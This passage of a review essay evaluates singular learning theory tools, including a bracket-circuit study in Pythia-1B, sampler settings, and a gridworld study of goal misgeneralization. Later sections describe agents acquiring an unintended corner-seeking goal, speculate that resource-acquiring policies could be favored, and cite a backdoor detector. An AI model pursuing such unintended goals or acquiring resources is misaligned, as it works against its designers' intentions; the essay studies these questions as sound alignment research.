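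Average curvature cannot fully explain the divergence that Cullen and colleagues found, but a quadratic loss could produce it. At their settings, if one direction's curvature rises from 10 to 20 and another's falls from 1 to 0.1, the trace rises by 9.1 while the quadratic formula's estimate falls by 0.24. The quadratic formula, applied to the measured curvatures at the sampler's temperature and pull, is therefore a stricter baseline than average curvature.

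## Comparison with a circuit found by intervention

Exact learning coefficients are available only in special cases, such as deep linear networks and losses that are polynomials in two weights (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, 2026). For a language model, the closest reference is a circuit, a set of components whose roles researchers have established by intervening on the network. Ji and colleagues identified a circuit in Pythia-1B without using geometry, then checked whether the geometry of the loss was consistent with it throughout training.

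### A circuit for matching brackets

The task is to predict the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets, with four bracket types and up to 16 levels of nesting. A known algorithm solves it with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the correct value of every intermediate quantity is known. Pythia-1B learned the task only partly. At the end of training, its top prediction was the right closing bracket at 59.5 percent of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86 percent of the time.

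To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero in turn. They then restored components to an ablated model one by one until it recovered 80 percent of the original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They used attention patterns and further interventions to assign roles to 26 of the 144 components. The first layer encodes the current token, eight components in the next layers update the stack, and five later heads look up which bracket to close. An MLP in layer 11 turns the result of that lookup into a closing bracket, and the last three MLPs adjust the prediction.

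They confirmed the account on 384 new strings. They had identified 24 directions that represent the stack in the outputs of the eight stack components. Removing these directions lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. The description is incomplete, because keeping only the directions they could name preserved 76 percent of the preference for the right bracket. Components' roles also change during training. In a simpler version of the task with two bracket types, one layer-7 head helped the model at step 1,000 but slightly hurt it by the end of training.

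### Measurements near the checkpoint

To study the geometry, they randomly changed the weights of one component at a time and measured how far the changed model's predictions at closing brackets diverged from the checkpoint's. They expressed the size of each change as a percentage of the root mean square of the weights in the same matrix at the end of training. A sample passed only if the divergence was at most 0.02 nats, the loss changed by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. Every sample passed for 99.96 percent of the combinations of component and checkpoint when the changes were 2.5 percent, but for only 52 percent of them when the changes were 20 percent.

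They compared four quantities with the effect of ablation:

- The Fisher trace is half the sum of the curvatures in all of a component's weight directions. Multiplied by s, the ratio of inverse temperature to pull from the quadratic formula, it gives the coefficient estimate when s is small.
- The gain Fisher is the curvature in a single direction, the one that multiplies the component's whole output by 1 + g.
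- The count of constrained directions is the quadratic formula at s = 1,000,000, where any direction with a curvature well above one millionth adds almost ½.
- The quartic coefficient measures how far the average loss departs from a parabola. For the loss u²/2 + cu⁴ it is 3c, so it is positive if the loss rises faster than the curvature predicts.

A component can become more important without becoming more complex, as measured by the learning coefficient. Suppose it contributes kθ to the mean of a normally distributed output with variance 1, and θ = 1 at the checkpoint. Raising k from 1 to 3 increases the effect of setting θ to zero from 0.5 to 4.5 nats. The Fisher trace also increases ninefold, but the learning coefficient remains ½.

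### Agreement at the end of training

For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the coefficient of every component with a sampler that accepts or rejects each step, which avoids the step-size errors of SGLD. The rank correlation between these estimates and the ablation results was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs. But s was only 10, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace. The 0.64 is therefore evidence that components matter more when the loss is steeper in their weights, and is only weak evidence about the number of constrained directions.

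On closing brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads. There were just 177 of these brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. Reducing each component's output by only 1 percent gave a correlation of 0.19, so the large size of an ablation doesn't explain the drop. The task is also different in natural text, where the model got 83.6 percent of closing brackets right and removing the stack directions lowered this only to 58.2 percent.

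The agreement also depends on how the weight changes are scaled. When Ji and colleagues gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, rather than proportional to the typical weight, the correlation rose to 0.86 on the synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. The new scaling is closer to the usual estimator, whose pull works the same way on every weight. The true coefficient doesn't change when weights are rescaled, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer either scaling. The low figure for natural text is thus partly a result of the original scaling.

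### Agreement during training

They then followed all 144 components through 154 published checkpoints, six of which they used only to choose settings. For each component, they correlated changes in each quantity between consecutive checkpoints with changes in the ablation effect, after removing what the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could predict. For every quantity other than the trace, they also removed what the trace could predict. The table gives median rank correlations. The last column uses the median ablation effect over all components instead of each component's own.

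| Quantity | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Against the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | not reported |
| Fisher trace, with gain Fisher held fixed | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 | not reported |

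A component's Fisher trace tracks its ablation effect over training, but almost equally well inside and outside the circuit. It also tracks the median ablation effect almost as well as the component's own, so most of the agreement is a trend across the whole model. Over training, the traces of two typical components correlate at 0.91, while their ablation effects correlate at 0.47. Some of the link is specific to the component, since its trace has a correlation of only 0.26 with the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component.

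Gain Fisher tracks a component's own ablation effect almost perfectly, which is less surprising given that it is effectively a small ablation. Ablation sets g to −1, and gain Fisher describes what happens when g is close to 0. For a head, gain Fisher is the curvature in one direction out of about 2.1 million. When gain Fisher is held fixed, the Fisher trace has almost no remaining link with ablation. The geometric quantity that best identifies a component's contribution is therefore one that a researcher could get by intervening on the component's output.

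The count is specific to each component, but it correlates only weakly with causal change in the circuit, the part of the model whose components have known roles. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger in directions that are already constrained, as in the kθ example. With the trace held fixed, the correlation is 0.09, so the count adds little information beyond the trace.

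A component's trace can change even when its own weights don't. To separate the causes, hybrid networks were built from pairs of nearby checkpoints. Each hybrid had three parts, the component's weights, the layers before it and the rest of the network, and each part could come from either checkpoint. Across 33 components, the component's own weights accounted for 21 percent of the changes in the trace, the earlier layers for 35 percent and the rest of the network for 44 percent. The rise in the trace late in training came entirely from the earlier layers. The component's own weights alone would have lowered it.

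Measuring components separately can also miss a function they share. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads reduced the preference for the right bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the separate effects, not the joint effect. In an extreme case, a network computes a + b − ab, with weights a and b both at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u²v², so each weight alone has a learning coefficient of 0, while the pair has a coefficient of ½.

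The only sign that geometry beyond curvature is related to function came from pairs of components. For 43 pairs in the circuit, a measure of how changing one component alters the network's response to the other correlated with the non-additive part of the effect of ablating both. The median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs.

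### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD with γ = 100 and nβ = 636, standard settings of the software library that most of this work uses. They ran it on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, the median change in the weights was 3.0 times their typical size with a small step size and 6.9 times with a step size ten times larger. None of the chains ended in the region where predictions are preserved.

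Most of the estimates were negative because the loss still sloped downward at the checkpoint. They used the ordinary loss on the actual closing brackets, which Pythia-1B had only partly learned to predict.

An earlier sweep over all checkpoints used a much weaker pull and an inverse temperature of 1.77, and noise dominated. At the final checkpoint, sampling the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats it would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. If the noisy models have about the same loss at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises whenever the checkpoint's loss falls. In this sweep, the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of −0.99 with the loss over the 154 checkpoints. This approximation explains much less of the variation after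 step 2,000, so the estimate did not depend only on the checkpoint's loss.

Strengthening the pull enough to keep the weights within 5 percent of their typical size would take a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss barely affects the sampler, so the draws reflect almost only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore checked each draw against the region directly.

Other studies' settings could have the same problem, but this experiment doesn't show that they do. A γ of 300, which several of them use, allows a standard deviation of 0.058 in a flat direction, or 2.4 times the typical weight in Pythia-1B. A short run with small steps would move the weights less, and other models have weights of different sizes. Reporting how much the weights changed, and the loss this caused, would settle the question for each study.

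### Consequences for restricted coefficients

Within the region where predictions hold, almost all of the estimate came from curvature. The quartic correction made up a median of 0.03 percent of it at s = 10,000. The Fisher information could therefore give a local estimate for one component on one kind of data without sampling. The estimate also did not converge. At high inverse temperatures it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in s, because no gap in the curvatures separates constrained directions from free ones. Cullen and colleagues found a similar dependence in a small network, where the estimate for one trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. In practice, a restricted coefficient for a language model is a measurement at a chosen scale and does not approximate λ.

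This affects the interpretation of the two-layer transformer most. By a rough conversion, that study's sampler settings would give a typical component of Pythia-1B an estimate about three quarters as large as its Fisher trace alone predicts. This supports the earlier interpretation that the induction head's high coefficient on code indicates a steeper loss. The clustering of heads by type is less affected, because the curves of different types diverged during training, which a single trend across the model can't explain. But the results from the hybrid networks weaken the case for inferring from one head's curve that the head itself changed.

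Restricting the data also makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues show that two datasets have the same true coefficient if the frequency of every input differs by at most a fixed factor between them and the loss is the divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. A mixture with 1 percent code therefore has the same coefficient as one with 50 percent code, although their estimates at a finite inverse temperature differ. That difference reflects how often each constraint appears in the data, not how many constraints there are.

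The other problem is that the chosen text doesn't fully determine what the estimate measures. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 components with a loss that depends only on which of the four closing brackets comes next, not on whether one comes at all. The median estimate fell by about a third on synthetic strings and by a factor of about 1,700 on natural text. Nearly all of the original estimate on natural text therefore concerned whether to expect a bracket, so it would be wrong to call it the complexity of bracket matching.

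When the sampler strays too far, the choice of data may hardly affect the estimates. In the early SGLD sweep, the rankings of components on synthetic and natural brackets had a median correlation of 0.89, while the rankings by ablation correlated at only 0.35. The high correlation is more likely a defect than the stability Ji and colleagues take it for, because the measure is supposed to pick out what a component does on particular data. Their local estimates at the final checkpoint didn't have this problem, as the two rankings correlated at 0.61, close to the 0.67 for ablation.

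The study is limited to one model, one synthetic task and, for most results, one batch of strings, although a second batch reproduced the results for 33 components. The choice of units again matters, because measuring changes relative to the current weights instead of the final ones gave Fisher trace curves that correlated at only 0.60 with the originals.

The comparison also doesn't test susceptibilities, since Ji and colleagues measured neither covariances between losses nor responses to a shift in the data. The weak correlation between susceptibilities and ablation in the two-layer transformer is a separate finding. The doubts about sampling do apply to susceptibilities, because Wang and Murfet also estimate their covariances from SGLD draws, as do Wang and colleagues for the reward model. These doubts matter less for their retraining results, since a reweighting that changes a model as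 predicted has worked whether or not the samples stayed local.

### How independent the evidence is

Most of the supporting studies come from one group of researchers. Daniel Murfet co-wrote the papers that introduced the local estimator, the restricted coefficients, susceptibilities and patterning, as well as the work on modes and on clusters of tokens. Jesse Hoogland co-wrote the papers on restricted coefficients and susceptibilities, and the benchmark of samplers on deep linear networks. *Announcing Timaeus* lists Murfet as research director and Hoogland as executive director of Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to AI alignment.

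Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who wrote the reward-model study, give their affiliation as Resolution. In posts on the Alignment Forum, Murfet announced that Resolution, first launched as Sequent, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for alignment research.

The studies share software, sampling methods and often the same small transformer or Pythia models, so an error in the shared parts could affect many of them at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent confirmations would be. This overlap is no reason to doubt any single result, and the group has published several of its own failures and open problems.

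The paper by Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, shares no authors with the group's papers, though it used the group's library for its SGLD comparisons. Cai's work on noise and slopes also comes from outside the group, as does the backdoor detector of Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, which provides the best independent support for covariances of losses. None of these studies repeats the experiments on head types or patterning. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the bracket study or an independent replication of it.

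## From a measurement to a claim about a behavior, concept or goal

The people who develop these tools want to use them on more than brackets and repeated phrases. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares today's AI with early steam engines, which needed a science of their own before people could prevent disasters. He presents singular learning theory as a candidate for that science, both for interpreting trained models and for aligning them. For alignment, one useful result would be a comparison of goals. If a researcher could show that one goal is simpler for a network than another, and that training favors simple solutions, she could predict which goal the network is likely to acquire. This argument has five premises:

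1. A researcher can specify a behavior as a loss on chosen inputs.
2. A lower learning coefficient means a simpler solution.
3. The number belongs to the behavior, and not to the whole model, the chosen component or the scale of the sampling.
4. Training prefers solutions as a Bayesian posterior does. Only predictions about what training will produce need this premise.
5. Results on tokens, brackets and style bias carry over to goals.

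### A behavior as a loss on chosen inputs

For a language model, a behavior looks easy to specify. "Closes brackets correctly" becomes the average loss at closing brackets. An agent has a return (its total reward, with later rewards counting less) instead of a loss. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) therefore use the regret. This is the best achievable average return minus the average return of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. They prove that Watanabe's free energy formula holds near a global minimum of the regret if no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. A deterministic environment meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy.

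In their environment, the agent controls a mouse in an 11 by 11 grid that contains a piece of cheese. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. In earlier work they cite, agents trained only with the cheese in the top-left corner learned to go to that corner, and still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

On episodes with the cheese in the corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" have the same loss, so a coefficient computed on those episodes can't measure the complexity of one goal rather than the other.

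Adding episodes in which the two goals differ can make the estimate negative, as in the earlier example with two conflicting losses, because an agent that seeks the corner is not at a minimum of the cheese-seeking loss on those episodes. One can avoid this by using the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues do. The estimate then reflects whatever the network does on those inputs, including its mistakes, and the researcher has to find out by other means which goal the network is pursuing. Ji and colleagues note the same limit for circuits, where geometric measurements alone can't show which computation has changed.

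So a researcher can specify a behavior on a list of inputs. A goal also covers inputs that are not on the list.

### Lower coefficients and simpler solutions

The case for the second premise rests on compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who first transmits a description of a model and then transmits data encoded with that model. Their code gives short descriptions to the predictions that many settings of the weights produce. They prove that if the network can represent the true distribution, the message is longer than the ideal one by

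λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. With λ = 10 and m = 1, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 samples adds 46 nats, or about 66 bits. The learning coefficient is therefore a description length in a precise sense, but for a code based on the network's own weights.

They connect this to quantization, which compresses a network by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are a distance h apart, the rounding error can put the weights anywhere in a cell of volume h^d, where d is the number of weights. Requiring the cell to be no larger than the low-loss set at tolerance ε gives a budget of about

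(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. The argument is informal, as they acknowledge, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin valley.

They quantized checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of allowed parameter values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats, and compared it with the estimated learning coefficient. Checkpoints with higher estimates needed more values. Linear fits had an R² of 0.98 over a large part of training, but excluded the remaining checkpoints. Other limits on the rise in loss gave similar results.

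This is valuable because quantization doesn't involve a sampler, so it checks the estimates by a different method on models whose true coefficients are unknown. However, the agreement could simply reflect that both quantities rose during training in every model. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would fit fairly well.

The experiment also doesn't confirm the formula. The theory concerns the limit of small tolerances, but the tolerance here is large, since a rise of 0.5 nats cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 39 percent. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ is at most d/2, so the formula allows at most half a bit per weight. Choosing between two values takes one bit, so the terms that the formula omits must account for most of the bits. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that their estimates are sensitive to the sampler settings and probably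 differ from the true values.

The bigger problem for claims about behaviors is that the experiment compared whole models. A behavior that uses a small part of the weights has little effect on the precision needed to store the whole model. A test suited to such claims would quantize one component at a time, measure the loss only on chosen inputs, and check whether the learning coefficient restricted to that component and those inputs predicts how much rounding the component tolerates.

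### What the number belongs to

In Pythia-1B, the link between the curvature of a component's loss and the component's causal effect was mostly a model-wide trend. The gridworld study shows a related problem with matching coefficients to behaviors, since one behavior can have many coefficients.

Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents with the same settings and different random seeds. At the end of training, nearly all the agents went straight to the cheese. The coefficient estimates for this behavior averaged 329, with a standard deviation of 85. In every run, the estimate gradually fell after the agent learned the behavior, while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. So the coefficient describes a particular set of weights, and different weights that produce the same behavior can have different coefficients.

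The range matters when two behaviors are close in complexity. Suppose their estimates are normally distributed with means of 300 and 330 and standard deviations of 85. A researcher with one network of each kind will rank the two behaviors in the wrong order about 40 percent of the time.

Comparing estimates within a single checkpoint partly defends the premise. If the weights, component and sampler settings are the same and only the inputs differ, then the inputs must cause any difference in the estimates. But the difference may reflect a steeper loss, as with the induction heads on code, rather than a difference in complexity. A sweep over temperatures can test this, though the estimates in Pythia-1B never leveled off. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, for claims limited to a specific checkpoint, component, set of inputs and scale.

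### Whether training behaves like a Bayesian posterior

The measurements don't depend on how training works. The localized posterior is only a rule for choosing how to perturb the weights, and it would work equally well on weights written by hand. The backdoor detector and the grouping of attention heads by type use the posterior only to choose perturbations.

Predicting which solution training will select requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches of data, ends up where the posterior has most of its probability. Retraining on reweighted data relies on the same assumption when it aims to change which solution training selects. Wang and Murfet call the assumption a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support, and they count the success of their retraining experiments as further evidence.

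Two older papers connect SGD to the Bayesian posterior under limited conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits are distributed approximately like the posterior near that optimum. This doesn't explain which optimum SGD reaches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) addresses that question. If the gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and the same at all weights, SGD would follow the Langevin equation, which is the basis of SGLD. At the right temperature, it would then reach each minimum with a probability proportional to the posterior mass around it, but the noise in a neural network isn't guaranteed to be this uniform.

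The most direct evidence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per experiment on two-class tasks, using images, movie reviews and radar data from the ionosphere. They stopped each run when the network classified every training example correctly. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they estimated each function's posterior probability, which is how often it would appear among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data.

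The functions' posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny group with high posterior probability. Even within this group, a function's posterior probability correlated strongly with the probability that SGD found it. The result held for several architectures and for variants of SGD such as Adam, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size.

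This is good evidence that training favors functions that occupy a large volume of weight space, at least on small tasks. But the posterior probabilities come from a Gaussian process approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues mention other work that found larger differences for networks of finite width. Two networks also count as the same function if they agree on the test examples, and differences between goals may appear only on other kinds of input.

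Volume also depends on a constant factor that the learning coefficient leaves out, and that factor matters at any finite amount of data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for networks with many parameters, the error in the asymptotic formula can be very large at finite data, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. A commenter in the debate over Joar Skalse's criticism of the theory had the opposite intuition, that realistic networks have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in the loss, but neither source gives a measurement that settles the question.

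If the formula were accurate and training followed it exactly, a difference of 1 in λ between two solutions with equal loss would give odds of n to 1 in favor of the simpler one. The bracket task has 200,000 training strings, so the odds would be 200,000 to 1, yet the hundred models trained on the original strings did not all learn the same rule. Either the coefficients of the two rules are very close, or the constants matter, or training follows the posterior only loosely.

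Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects instead that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well. He co-authored the study by Mingard and colleagues, so he doesn't dispute that training resembles Bayesian inference. He describes a model with 15 weights that satisfies the theory's conditions and can represent polynomials up to the fourth degree. In such a model, a function that looks less plausible can have the lower learning coefficient. He thinks generalization depends on which functions the weights represent and how much of the weight space each one fills, and that the theory takes this mapping from weights to functions as given.

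In the replies to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the main defender agreed that the coefficient isn't a measure of absolute simplicity. It measures how much more information it takes, within a particular model, to make an almost correct solution slightly more accurate. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than data points can generalize at all, but said it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He also conceded that some popular accounts of the theory had given readers the wrong impression.

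Skalse called his polynomial example pathological and said that low coefficients almost certainly correlate with simplicity in real neural networks. But he said this correlation is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the mathematics. Another commenter compared the theory with the rule that light takes the locally fastest path, which makes real predictions but doesn't imply that the path is simple. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré suggested that Skalse should have started with the gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently shows. He added that the approach Skalse prefers could itself count as part of the theory.

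By the end, the two sides agreed on nearly all of the mathematics. They also agreed that a goal that is simple to describe in words may be complex for a particular network, and vice versa. This matters for claims about goals because it means nobody can infer a goal's coefficient from its description.

### From brackets to goals

Of the published work, the gridworld study comes closest to addressing goals. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agents went through up to three stages, each with a recognizable behavior. The table gives the estimates for the 25 agents.

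| Stage | What the agent does | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Middle | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if the cheese lies on such a path | 126 | 47 |
| Final | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

When an agent moved from one stage to the next, its regret fell sharply and its estimated learning coefficient rose sharply, as the free energy formula predicts for a Bayesian learner. Elliott and colleagues checked that the estimate isn't just the regret inverted, and found a clearly nonlinear relationship between the two across the 23 runs that showed all three stages (p ≈ 0.0001). The overall size of the weights grew smoothly, without stages.

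The middle stage is a goal that the designer probably didn't intend, and an agent whose training stopped there would keep it. According to the formula, a simpler policy with a higher regret can win as long as

Δλ > (n / log n) · ΔG

where Δλ is how much lower its coefficient is, ΔG is how much higher its regret is, and n is the number of episodes. Elliott and colleagues conclude that a policy can be misaligned because a simpler solution beats the intended one, and not only because training was too short or went wrong.

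The rising estimates fit this explanation but don't establish it, because an agent that builds complicated behavior out of simpler behavior would also show rising complexity, whether or not training weighs regret against volume. Elliott and colleagues state that the relationship between their posterior and SGD is an open problem.

The formula's result also depends on the units of the reward. In the table, the coefficients of the middle and final stages differ by about 203. If their regrets differ by 0.05, the switch comes at about 43,000 episodes. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the difference in regret to 0.5 and leaves the coefficients the same, so the switch comes at about 3,300. A language model's loss is a log-probability, which fixes the unit, but an agent's reward has no natural unit. A claim that a bad goal is simple enough to be favored therefore needs a scale that the theory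 doesn't provide.

In the most relevant experiment, Elliott and colleagues took agents trained on a mixture of cheese positions and estimated their learning coefficients only on episodes with the cheese in the corner. Seeking the corner and seeking the cheese both have zero regret on those episodes, but the estimate still often spiked or changed slope when an agent switched from the first behavior to the second.

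The trace was noisy, however, and its estimates varied much more within each stage and from agent to agent than estimates on the training mixture did. Elliott and colleagues think better sampler settings might help, but they did not look for them. A spike also shows when something changed in the weights, but not what the agent now seeks. They identified the agent's goal from its policy, by comparing its actions in every state with known templates, which was possible because the environment has only 14,520 states.

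The other successes also needed inputs that distinguish the alternatives, such as the left-out bracket strings and the benchmark prompts that expose style bias. There is little evidence that the methods work when no such inputs are available.

Elliott and colleagues go further and suggest that acquiring resources may be useful in many environments and simpler to represent than a separate policy for each. If so, a posterior could give more weight to a resource-acquiring policy even if its regret were higher. This remains speculation, because the gridworld has nothing like resources and no experiment has estimated the learning coefficient of such a policy.

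### Two policies that agree in training

We can use a model with two weights to see what each tool can and can't reveal about a goal. The agent's output is a·c + b·k, where c is the direction of the corner and k is the direction of the cheese, each +1 or −1. In training, the cheese is always in the corner, with c = k = 1, and the correct output is 1, so the loss is (a + b − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 0 give an agent that seeks the corner, and a = 0, b = 1 give one that seeks the cheese. Both have zero training loss.

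When the cheese is on the other side, c = 1 and k = −1. The right output is then −1, and the loss on this separating input is (a − b + 1)². The table gives the results for an inverse temperature of 100 and a pull of 100.

| Measurement | Corner-seeker | Cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient estimate on training inputs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Susceptibility of the training loss to separating inputs | +0.00003 | +0.00003 |
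| Coefficient estimate on separating inputs, relative to the agent's own output | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between the training loss and the loss on a separating input, relative to the agent's own output | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on separating inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Coefficient estimate on separating inputs, with the right answers | −384 | 0.40 |
| Susceptibility of the loss on separating inputs to more such inputs | −0.32 | −0.0008 |

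The first five rows are identical for the two agents. Neither agent's training constrains the weights that matter on the separating input, so the correlation is zero and the backdoor detector would flag that input for both. Since the coefficients on the training inputs are equal, the free energy formula also gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

The last three rows distinguish the agents, but all three require separating inputs with the right answers, and the ordinary loss is the easiest test for anyone who has those. The estimate of −384 only shows that the corner-seeker is not at a minimum. The susceptibility of −0.32 is more informative because it predicts how the agent would respond to new data. If separating inputs made up one percent of the training data, the average loss on them under the localized posterior would fall from 4.02 to about 3.7. A researcher could use this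 prediction to choose which episodes to add, but it doesn't show whether training would then leave the corner-seeking solution altogether.

Real networks are less symmetrical than this model, and the corner-only estimates in the gridworld suggest that two policies that behave the same in training can have different coefficients. To interpret the difference, a researcher would first need estimates from agents whose goals are known. One could train many corner-seekers and cheese-seekers, estimate their coefficients only on episodes with the cheese in the corner, and count how often an agent's goal can be predicted from its estimate alone. The two groups would need different training data to acquire different goals, so the researcher would also have to show that the estimate reflects the goal and not some other effect of the data.
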